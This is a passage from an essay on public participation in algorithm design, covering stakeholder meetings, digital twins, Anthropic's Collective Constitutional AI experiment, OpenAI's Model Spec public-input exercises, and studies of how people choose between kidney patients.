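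This is a good argument for short meetings, but it doesn't explain why they are so often about the interface. Tenants could spend the same two hours discussing whether the housing algorithm should favour overcrowded families or those who have waited a long time, instead of the layout of its screen. Delgado and colleagues also reject the idea that some participation is always better than none. A token meeting can exploit people's time, strengthen those who already have power, or take the place of something better.

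The second reply is that ordinary people lack the expertise. Interviewees said stakeholders didn't know how the technology worked or couldn't describe their own values clearly. That is sometimes true, but a tenant doesn't need to understand how a model is trained to say which mistake would be worse. Yu and colleagues' display of models that predict reoffending is one way to explain such a choice. Delgado and colleagues suggest explaining AI's capabilities before people take part, the specific system's capabilities during the sessions, and how the system reached a result when people later use it.

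Teams that lack the expertise often bring in user research specialists to mediate between them and stakeholders. These specialists can translate well in both directions, but they also decide which stakeholders to invite and which remarks to pass on. One interviewee on the technical side of a project "hardly got to talk to them at all", and an engineer in that position has little chance to ask stakeholders what they meant.

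Scale is the hardest problem. One interviewee was designing a matching system for a platform with hundreds of thousands of members, of whom only a few hundred were available at any time, so the best match kept changing. No group could vote on every case, but people can decide on the rule and let the software apply it. A few dozen randomly chosen members could debate the rule over a weekend. A panel that small can't show exactly what all the members think, and it may miss small groups altogether. But panelists can learn the facts and change their minds, which members answering a quick poll have little chance to do.

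### Simulated stakeholders

Language models offer a cheaper way to avoid all three problems. A team can give a model a description of a person, or that person's past answers, and have it predict how the person would respond to something new. Researchers call a simulation built from one person's real answers a digital twin.

The best twins are fairly accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives figures for twins of 2,058 Americans who had answered questions on their personality, reasoning, economic choices and other matters. The twins correctly predicted about 72 per cent of answers. People don't answer consistently either, so researchers also report

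normalised accuracy = the twin's accuracy / the person's own consistency when asked again

This score was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the twin predicted people's answers as well as people repeated them. The score implies that people repeated their own answers about 82 per cent of the time.

Building those twins took 500 questions per person. To make one for someone it has never reached, such as a food pantry client, a team would have to guess from age, income and other general facts, which seems to work much less well. *Synthetic Personalities* reports a test in which giving an ordinary chatbot a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. It also reports that, across several model families, training a raw model to be an assistant made it less like people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also warn about simulated participants in *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants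 Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*.

More detail about a person doesn't necessarily make a simulation of them more accurate. The subtitle of *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) refers to "Why Richer Personas Fail to Deliver Individual Fidelity", and the main title suggests that simulated people tend to give the average answer to each question. High overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose 80 of 1,000 tenants strongly object to letting the housing algorithm use their medical records. A simulation that predicts no strong objections would be right about 92 per cent of tenants but miss every objector. Under the value dams and flows method, strong objections from 8 per cent could be enough to block the feature.

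Researchers are now trying to work out when simulation is good enough, as the titles of *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) indicate. Both papers concern surveys and measurement, where accuracy is the right standard. Models are also improving quickly, which raises the question of what would follow if a digital twin were always right.

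Correctly predicting that stakeholders would agree to an algorithm is not the same as getting their consent. A surgeon who knows for certain that a patient would agree to an operation must still ask, because consent is the patient's act and gives the surgeon a permission that a correct prediction does not. The patient may also want to ask questions, set conditions or simply have the choice.

Emergencies are the main exception, and a narrow one. De Masi and colleagues discuss hospitals that record children's resuscitations to train staff and AI systems. Because nobody can calmly ask a parent for permission at that moment, De Masi and colleagues suggest that the hospital could start recording on its own authority. Within 48 hours, it would contact the family, explain each possible use of the footage and let them allow or refuse each one. Until then, the most restrictive settings would apply.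 The hospital would rely on a presumption about what the family wants only until it could ask them, and would then follow their answer. This exception doesn't cover a team that spends a year designing a housing algorithm, because the team has plenty of time to ask.

Simulated objections are more useful than simulated consent. If a twin predicts that disabled tenants will object to a rule, the team has found a possible problem early and with little effort. The team learns much less from a prediction that they will not object. In either case, it should still ask the tenants. The team can also rewrite a simulation until it stops predicting objections, whereas real objectors can demand an answer, find allies, or go to a court or a newspaper.

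Taking part can also change people's minds. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees found that many stakeholders ended the process with different priorities, and compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target". Some first thought about their own access to a resource, then wondered whether they should care more about poverty. A twin built from their earlier answers would reproduce priorities they no longer held.

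The food charity's preference models are easier to defend because most participants chose the model that would vote for them, much like appointing a proxy. This authorisation is the important difference. A model needs it from the person it represents, who must also be able to correct or withdraw the model.

### Seven tests

Evidence about influence has to come from the process, since participants' satisfaction can mislead. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a project that maps participatory AI, applies a similar principle. It lists a project only if documents show a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about it. The following tests ask for more than a documented channel:

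| Test | A project passes if | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | People speak before the team fixes the objective | Dates of meetings, contracts and design decisions |
| Scope | They can discuss the objective, data, errors and whether to build at all | The agenda, and a list of anything already settled |
| Information | They know how the system could affect them and can compare alternatives | The materials, and participants' own accounts of the main trade-off |
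| Representation | The people who would suffer from its mistakes take part or choose who speaks for them | A list of affected groups, set against who came and who selected them |
| Power | They can change or stop the design, or force a decision by a body that can | A rule that the organisation agreed to beforehand |
| Reasoned answer | Someone with authority replies to each main objection | Published replies, with any resulting changes |
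| Continued say | After launch, people can report harm and trigger a review or a pause | Reports received, time taken to respond, and changes made |

Consulting stakeholders early can conflict with informing them well, because they have little to examine before a prototype exists. A team can meet with them twice, first to discuss the project's purpose and then to have them try a working version. This counts as meaningful voice only if the first meeting can lead the team to end the project and the second can lead it to reconsider the purpose.

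Representation is hard to judge from a list of names. Delgado and colleagues found teachers speaking for children, actors playing patients, and technology company employees standing in for people from similar backgrounds. Stand-ins can be necessary, since a young child can't assess an algorithm. But the team should say whom each person stands in for and why that group isn't taking part. It should also check the stand-in's account with at least some of the people concerned, because stand-ins can disagree, as parents and teachers often do about what a child needs.

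The power test doesn't require a veto for every group. If every group had one, each could block rules that helped the others, so landlords could stop any rule that helped tenants. A weaker right can be enough if it lets stakeholders take their objections to someone accountable. For example, a tenants' panel could have the right to send its objections to the elected council, which would have to vote before the project continued. Amsterdam's welfare council had no such right. If stakeholders can't stop a design or force a decision on it, the organisation may still learn a good deal from them, but it should call the process consultation.

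Visible changes are useful evidence of influence, but they can mislead in both directions. A team may adopt a suggestion it had already planned to carry out, or make ten small changes to avoid a large one. It may also reject a proposal for a reason its proposers accept. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* defines participation as influence that can be linked to changes in a system or its governance, which would leave out that last case. A reasoned answer should count as evidence of meaningful voice even when the answer is no, provided it addresses the objection. "We value your feedback" doesn't address it, and neither does defending the algorithm's accuracy to someone who objected to its purpose.

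The tests should be applied more strictly when the stakes are higher. A music service can reasonably choose its own objective and see whether listeners stay. Tenants can't easily leave a housing list, and a mistake could leave them without a home, so the city should have to pass all seven tests.

A continued say also depends on engineering work done before launch. If parents can withdraw permission to use a recording of their child, the hospital must be able to find every copy. De Masi and colleagues point out that hospitals often keep records for care, training and quality checks in separate systems, with no standard way to trace data between them. Such a hospital could offer parents the right to withdraw and then be unable to honour it.

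## Public input into the written rules of language models

A company that makes a general-purpose language model can't contact everyone with a stake in it, because more than a billion people use AI and their use affects many others. Anthropic publishes a constitution and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, each describing how the company wants its models to behave. Both companies have run exercises that let members of the public influence such rules.

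For public input to work, someone has to turn a participant's view into a written rule, use the rule in training, and check that the model's behaviour has changed. The participant can lose influence at each step.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first of its kind.

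The project used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's existing training method. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many of these choices are used to train a scoring system, and the model is then trained to give answers that score well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate principles like these much more easily than the private choices of paid raters.

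A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its records did not allow matching by race. Participants had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this filter because pilots without it attracted a lot of spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can easily hear of a product without reading about it and discussing it, so the sample probably missed many who encounter chatbots at work or in a benefits office and take no interest in the technology.

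Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They did not discuss the statements or see examples of how a model might apply them.

Moderators cut the list to 275 statements. Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense, and the moderators reworded unclear statements where they could, so less public input was lost than the size of the cut suggests. But they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. A model that can send emails could report it, and a company might want the public's view on whether it should.

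### Agreement across groups

The researchers did not simply choose the statements with the most votes. Polis places people who vote alike near each other on a map and divides the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (Together they come to 1,094, more than the 1,002 people sampled.) Each statement *s* then gets a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

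Each P is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of that group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if there is any group in which nobody agrees.

Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200:

| | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Total support | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 688 of 800 (86%) | 172 of 200 (86%) | 860 | 0.74 |
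| Statement B | 780 of 800 (97.5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 860 | 0.39 |

A and B would tie in an ordinary vote. A has a much higher group score because most of the smaller group does not support B. The cut-off in the experiment was 0.723, so only A would have become a rule.

The score partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, because a large group can't outvote a smaller one that Polis has identified. But it gives little protection to a minority spread across the groups. If 8 per cent of each of two groups strongly objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the score would be 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. The statement would pass easily, although the value dams and flows method might block it.

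The score also keeps the most divisive questions out of the constitution. A statement scores below 0.5 and fails if most members of any one group do not agree with it. The researchers' starting statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. If the groups had taken opposite sides on these, neither could have become a rule. Users would still ask the model about these issues, and its answers would depend on its other training, which the company controls.

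### How many ideas to keep

There was no natural cut-off for accepting public statements. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's published constitution, which they called the Standard constitution, and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two documents to be similar so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair. This was sensible for an experiment, but the number of ideas in the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

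The resulting cut-off of 0.723 was close to the median score of 0.70, so many statements were probably near the line. Each statement received at most 139 votes on average, about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With that many votes, a statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.11, so chance would have decided many borderline cases.

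A statement's score also depends on the number of groups. If Polis had found a third group that also gave Statement A 86 per cent support, A's score would have dropped from 0.74 to 0.64, below the cut-off, even though the statement was just as popular.

### From statements to training principles

Researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. They tried to change as little as possible, but the new format sometimes changed the meaning:

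| Statement people voted on | Training principle |
|---|---|
| "AI should never control humans" | Choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
| "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" | Choose the response that "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty" |
| "AI should not show others how to harm themselves" | "Do NOT choose responses that show users how to harm themselves" |

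The first two statements are prohibitions, but the principles only compare two answers. If both answers endorse cruelty, the judge still picks the milder one. The principle on self-harm kept its prohibition, so the team could have kept the others too, perhaps by letting the judge reject both answers.

Merging also removed emphasis. The team combined ten statements about objectivity and bias into four principles because it did not want an idea to gain weight just because several people had submitted it. The Standard constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". The two constitutions therefore differed in emphasis as well as content.

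By the researchers' count, the Public and Standard constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The Public constitution put more stress on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Some of the overlap came from the researchers, who started the vote with 21 statements of their own. Seven of these were inspired by the Standard constitution, and at least two of the seven reached the final list almost word for word. Participants voted for these statements, but the ideas in them came from Anthropic.

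### How the two models compared

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the practice prompts.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

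The last two rows are Elo scores, based on people's choices between two models' answers. People would prefer a model with a 22-point lead about 53 per cent of the time, so even the largest difference is small. The paper labels the last row "harmfulness" in its table but discusses harmlessness in its text. If the text is right, raters slightly preferred the Standard model.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that can't be answered from the given facts and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which fits the public's concern for accessibility.

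The experiment can't show that public participation caused this result. A constitution written by a few employees might have had the same effect if it also stressed impartiality. The test of the food charity's algorithm had the same limitation. The team also trained only one model on each constitution, so the experiment doesn't show how much two models trained on the same rules would differ.

On political questions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of both conservative and liberal Americans' opinions than the Standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and one that avoids taking sides will sound less like any of them. The similarity between a model's opinions and the public's is therefore a poor measure of whether the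 model follows the public's rules.

Two of the researchers also wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the Public and Standard models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. When the researchers quoted principles from the public list to the Public model, its responses tended to agree with them. This agreement doesn't show that the model follows or understands the principles.

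Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate whether such models follow specific principles. There is reason to doubt that they do, because a principle affects training only when the two answers being compared differ in a relevant way. A principle about accessibility, for example, has little effect when the prompt asks for help with a crime. Both models were trained on the same harmlessness prompts, and Huang and colleagues concede that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as when the most helpful answer was also the most dangerous.

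The instructions told participants that their rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The chatbot was trained for an experiment, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's ranking exercise

People can agree that an AI should be fair and still disagree about which answer is fair. OpenAI avoided this problem by asking people to judge answers and inferring rules from their choices. By February 2025, it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader input. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes an exercise of similar size.

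The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For every prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking, in their native language if they preferred. OpenAI chose the prompts. It generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o.

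To find out where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same four answers. This "Model Spec Ranker" agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

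The 80 per cent figure needs a comparison. Four answers make six pairs, so if agreement means putting a pair in the same order, a random ranking would score 50 per cent on average and a ranking with one neighbouring pair swapped would score 83 per cent. It would help to know how often two participants agreed with each other, because if that was also about 80 per cent, the ranker did as well as could be expected.

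OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on data related to human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec. The ranker may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Spec said. OpenAI could test this by giving the ranker no Spec, or one with some rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would be weak evidence that the public supports the written rules.

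OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals:

- **Automated:** a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants.
- **Human-first:** a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, then a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read a million explanations, so the human-first method will become harder to use as more people take part.

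Neither method included checking with participants that a proposed rule was what they meant. OpenAI had only about 1,000 participants, all of whom had already written explanations, so it could have sent each of them a few draft rules to approve or correct, much as the food charity's researchers had participants inspect their models.

### What OpenAI did with the proposals

OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they were impractical. It separated changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended but the wording was unclear. This distinction matters when judging participants' influence, since a clarification may leave the intended behaviour unchanged.

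Its stated reasons for caution concern political persuasion and erotica in particular. Participants judged single answers, so they had no reason to consider what might happen if someone used the model to send tailored political messages to millions of voters. They also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent.

These are good reasons not to adopt a rule straight from a ranking exercise, but weaker reasons for leaving the matter to the company's internal reviewers. OpenAI could have explained the risks to a smaller group of participants, given them a day to discuss the trade-off, and asked again. If they still wanted a more permissive rule, OpenAI would have had to disagree with people who had by then heard the arguments.

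The two exercises limited participants' influence at different stages. Anthropic's participants wrote many of the rules, but only an experimental model used the full list. OpenAI's participants never voted on a rule, but their rankings could change the document that guides a widely used product.

### The documents of 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" among its authors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, counted fifteen outside reviewers by name, two of them Catholic clergy. This expert review may well have improved the text, but it gave the general public no role.

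The new format would also make the 2023 method hard to repeat. Willison puts the document at over 35,000 tokens, or roughly 26,000 words. It explains Anthropic's reasoning at length, whereas Polis uses single sentences that people can accept or reject in a few seconds. The public could still take part by judging difficult cases or choosing between two versions of a disputed passage.

Public input has a limited role in how OpenAI writes its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, including comment forms, published criticism and organised exercises. Any employee can propose a change, and "cross-functional stakeholders", here meaning people inside the company, approve the final text.

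The next major revision came in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It attributes the change mainly to models becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the revision as part of the company's work on value alignment. Some of the wording may come from the 2025 survey, but there is no sign that new public input shaped the revision.

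In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one but objects that it drops or plays down instructions such as "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The disagreement is about values, and he could raise it only after OpenAI had published the text.

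Under the revised Spec, the model should help users reflect but should not treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI's own survey method falls short of this standard because the company inferred which rules people would want without asking them to confirm the result.

OpenAI checks model behaviour more thoroughly than the 2023 experiment did. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible, and it reports that newer models comply better. OpenAI says its models still depart from the Spec because training can lag behind revisions, can accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and cannot cover every situation. To trace the public's influence on behaviour, OpenAI would need to mark the rules that came from its survey and report compliance with them separately.

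### Who counts when almost everyone is affected

Almost everyone is a stakeholder in a widely used language model, including people who have never used a chatbot. For example, an employer may ask a model to summarise a job applicant's letter. As with UrbanSim, the definition of a stakeholder is too broad to help organisers decide whom to invite. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that the organisers of each exercise should state which public it is meant to represent.

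A random sample of 1,000 people measures the opinion of a billion about as well as that of a million, to within about 3 percentage points. Drawing the sample fairly is much harder than making it large enough. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has around 4 per cent of the world's people. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, so an estimate for one of them could easily be off by 16 points.

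A perfectly representative sample of the world's population would be a good way to choose a model's default tone or decide how much it should hedge. It would be less suitable for a rule about responding to hints of suicide. That rule matters most to people at risk, their families and crisis line workers, and few of them would be among 1,000 random participants. For rules like this, a company should consult a separate panel of the people who would suffer most from a mistake.

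OpenAI suggests it might one day offer several defaults reflecting different sets of values. This could settle many disputes about tone or religion, much as Wikipedia's organisers could each choose different people from the same list. It would not settle disputes about harm to others. Someone who picks a permissive setting for political persuasion, for example, is also choosing for the voters who receive the messages.

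### Who keeps the final decision

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the final say over their rules. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt a public proposal the higher the rule ranks in its hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the hard rules at the top, which neither users nor developers can override.

This order can be defended for the many hard rules that exist to prevent catastrophes, since a survey in which people rank chatbot answers is a bad way to decide how much a model may reveal about making weapons. But other hard rules concern privacy or the law, where companies have no special moral expertise. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not settle ethical trade-offs and that written rules give people something to debate. By the same reasoning, the technical knowledge of the company's experts does not settle those trade-offs either.

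Governments could set these rules instead, but in the United States their power to do so is limited. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe intense federal interest in the values of AI models, including executive orders and purchasing rules, and warn that regulating the documents' contents raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Many people would also be uneasy about a government dictating what a chatbot may say about politics.

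Newer proposals would give the task to citizens outside both companies and governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in 2026, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Their assembly would consider how fast AI should advance, not how a chatbot should answer, but their concern about independence applies to both. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure a company's rival if the company engages them and defines the thresholds they use. A survey whose questions, answers and interpretation all come from one company has a similar weakness.

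A company could let the public decide more without giving up control of the whole document. Before the next survey, it could let an independent body choose the questions. It could also commit in advance to a rule, such as adopting any proposal with strong support in every opinion group or publishing its reasons for refusing within three months. OpenAI already publishes a changelog with the Spec, and could list each public proposal there with its decision and reason.

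## Influencing a design and being understood by the system

The claim that people shaped a system's design is independent of the claim that the system understands them. Language models make the two easy to confuse because they can both apply a rule and discuss the reasons behind it.

Suppose the members of a housing cooperative write their own rule for sharing out flats. Applicants get one point for each year of waiting, three for each child who sleeps in a parent's room and two for a medical need. The members have argued over every number, and they vote on changes each spring. A spreadsheet adds up the points. The members have full design-level influence, but the spreadsheet cannot understand anything about an applicant's situation. If the office loses a woman's form for two years, she gets two points too few and must find a person who can see why that is unfair.

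A system may understand a person very well even though she has no influence over it. Suppose a property company has a language model interview its applicants and rank them by income, and no applicant can change that instruction. One applicant says she needs to live near her mother, who has dementia and wanders at night. The model infers that "near" means close enough to walk there at three in the morning, so a flat on a direct bus route won't do. It still ranks her below richer applicants.

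As with the spreadsheet, stakeholders had some effect on the design of the algorithms in the Wikipedia, food charity, kidney and Amsterdam cases, though none of these algorithms understood the people it ranked.

### What moral understanding requires

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013) asks in *Moral Testimony* why it seems odd to take moral beliefs on trust, as people do with facts about chemistry. One answer she discusses is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgements. On her account, understanding why something is right or wrong consists of several abilities. Someone who has it can:

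- follow another person's explanation
- explain the matter in their own words
- draw the moral conclusion from the reasons for it
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, where the reasons are slightly different
- start from a conclusion, in the original case or a similar one, and give the right reasons for it

The correction to kidney waiting times shows how understanding an answer differs from simply knowing it. Suppose a hospital clerk reads in a memo that it was wrong to delay the start of Black patients' waiting time, because the delay came from a laboratory formula and not from the state of their kidneys. A clerk who only trusts the memo can correct the records of every patient it covers, but one who understands it can also see that patients of any race deserve the same correction if a faulty machine inflated their results, and that a patient who chose to register late does not.

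Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that this account is too narrow. She thinks moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much in gaining it. A nurse who has been on dialysis may recognise at once what another year of waiting would do to a patient, even if she explains it no better than her colleagues. If Sliwa is right, a machine with no experience of illness would need another way to learn what the nurse knows.

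Understanding a stakeholder differs slightly from understanding morality, because people's reasons can be bad. A system could grasp exactly why a resident wants longer prison sentences, and predict what the resident would say about a new case, even if the reason is bad. But the same abilities matter for both kinds of understanding. A system that only predicts verdicts may lack them, just as a court reporter may learn to guess a judge's rulings without learning any law.

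### Turning choices about patients into weights

The best evidence on this gap comes from three studies of how people choose between kidney patients. The research teams shared several members from Duke University.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) worked on kidney exchanges, where patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets allow equally many, and the researchers wanted the public's values to break the tie.

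The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four facts about patients that a policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People most often named age as a fact to consider, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers then gave each of these three facts two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients, and asked 289 other people to choose between the patients in every possible pair.

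They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the food charity's preference models, to everyone's answers together. It gives each patient *i* a score *p*ᵢ so that

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Share of choices won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
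| 30 | Heavy | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that people would choose the first patient over the second 81 per cent of the time (1 / 1.236).

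In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, however, patients of the most favoured type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured type. Almost all of this difference was among patients whose own blood type, or whose donor's, made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) hardly changed the results. Only the order mattered, and counting how often people chose each patient would have given the same order.

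Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights. They say weights for actual use would need input from doctors, policymakers and participants in the exchange.

The survey influenced the design of the simulated exchange, but the scores don't include anyone's reasons. One person might rank heavy drinkers lower because alcohol could damage the new kidney, and another because they think drinkers brought the illness on themselves. Their answers would produce the same data. But they would disagree about a patient who drank heavily for years and stopped a decade ago, because the first person would have little reason left to worry about the new kidney, while the second would still blame the patient.

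### Asking the same people again

Preference models usually rely on answers that people give once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether such answers stay the same over time. They ran two studies in which people judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in a different order. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, and analysed the responses of the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

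When one patient had a clear advantage, almost everyone agreed and kept to the same answer. In one harder pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. People chose A 53 per cent of the time, and about 14 per cent of answers went against the person's own usual choice. Given how much participants varied, two answers from the same person would have differed roughly one time in five.

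In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed at least one answer when they saw the same pair again. Carelessness was probably not the main cause, since people took about 11 to 14 seconds over answers that broke with their usual choice, compared with 9 to 10 seconds over the others. They changed their answers most often when a model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. In the larger study, predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched for 80 per cent of pairs, and those from models of different people matched for 73 per cent. The gap between these figures is a poor measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each session model learned from only 60 choices, while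 the models of different people used all of their sessions. For an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly, the session models' predictions matched for only 89 per cent of pairs. So around half of the 20 per cent disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

Someone who changes their answer may think the two patients have equally good claims. That is a consistent view, and a good policy could reflect it by drawing lots or using waiting time. A model that always ranks one patient above the other hides the tie. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care about the outcome even if the person choosing is indifferent, and they recommend repeating difficult questions before relying on the answers for a serious decision.

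### How people decide, and what a linear model leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public to learn the reasons behind people's choices. They asked each person to imagine helping a hospital committee design its rules, then to choose one patient from each of three pairs and talk through the choice.

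One of the pairs was a version of the hard case above, and 12 of the 20 chose patient A. One person thought the other advantages cancelled out and chose A for having waited longer. Another thought A's dependant might be a child, and said ten more years could be the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult". Both chose A, but they would probably disagree if A had waited less time than B, or if the dependant were 40. With more questions, a model could estimate how much each of them cares about waiting time, but it could not detect that the second person was thinking about a child growing up, because the data did not include the dependant's age.

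Some participants gave each patient points, much as the food charity's linear models scored recipients. But the interviews also revealed a lot that a model with fixed weights leaves out.

**Thresholds.** Half of the participants treated some fact as important only past a certain point, or otherwise did not count it in equal steps. One cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Suppose that person assigns 1 to having any and 0 to having none. The straight line that best fits patients with zero, one and two dependants rises by 0.5 for each dependant. It therefore shows only half the difference this person sees between none and one, and the same difference between one and two, where this person sees none.

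Some people thought dependants mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. A linear model gives dependants the same weight whatever the patient's age. In Freedman and colleagues' pooled scores, the effect of skin cancer also varied with age. Among people who rarely drank, it cut a 30-year-old's score to 24 per cent of its level without cancer, but a 70-year-old's only to 34 per cent.

Four of the 20 changed their opinion about what mattered while explaining it, and six were unsure of their judgements, some because they wanted more information. A fitted weight does not show whether someone changed their mind or was unsure.

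Some participants used a patient's past behaviour to predict whether the new kidney would last, and others used it to decide whether the patient deserved it. Several thought it unfair to count obesity against someone when poverty or genes might have caused it. A single weight on drinking or obesity combines these different kinds of reason.

A more flexible model can learn thresholds and interactions. Boerstler and colleagues' non-linear models matched about 90 per cent of each person's choices. But such models need many answers, are harder for the person to check, and still only predict what that person will choose.

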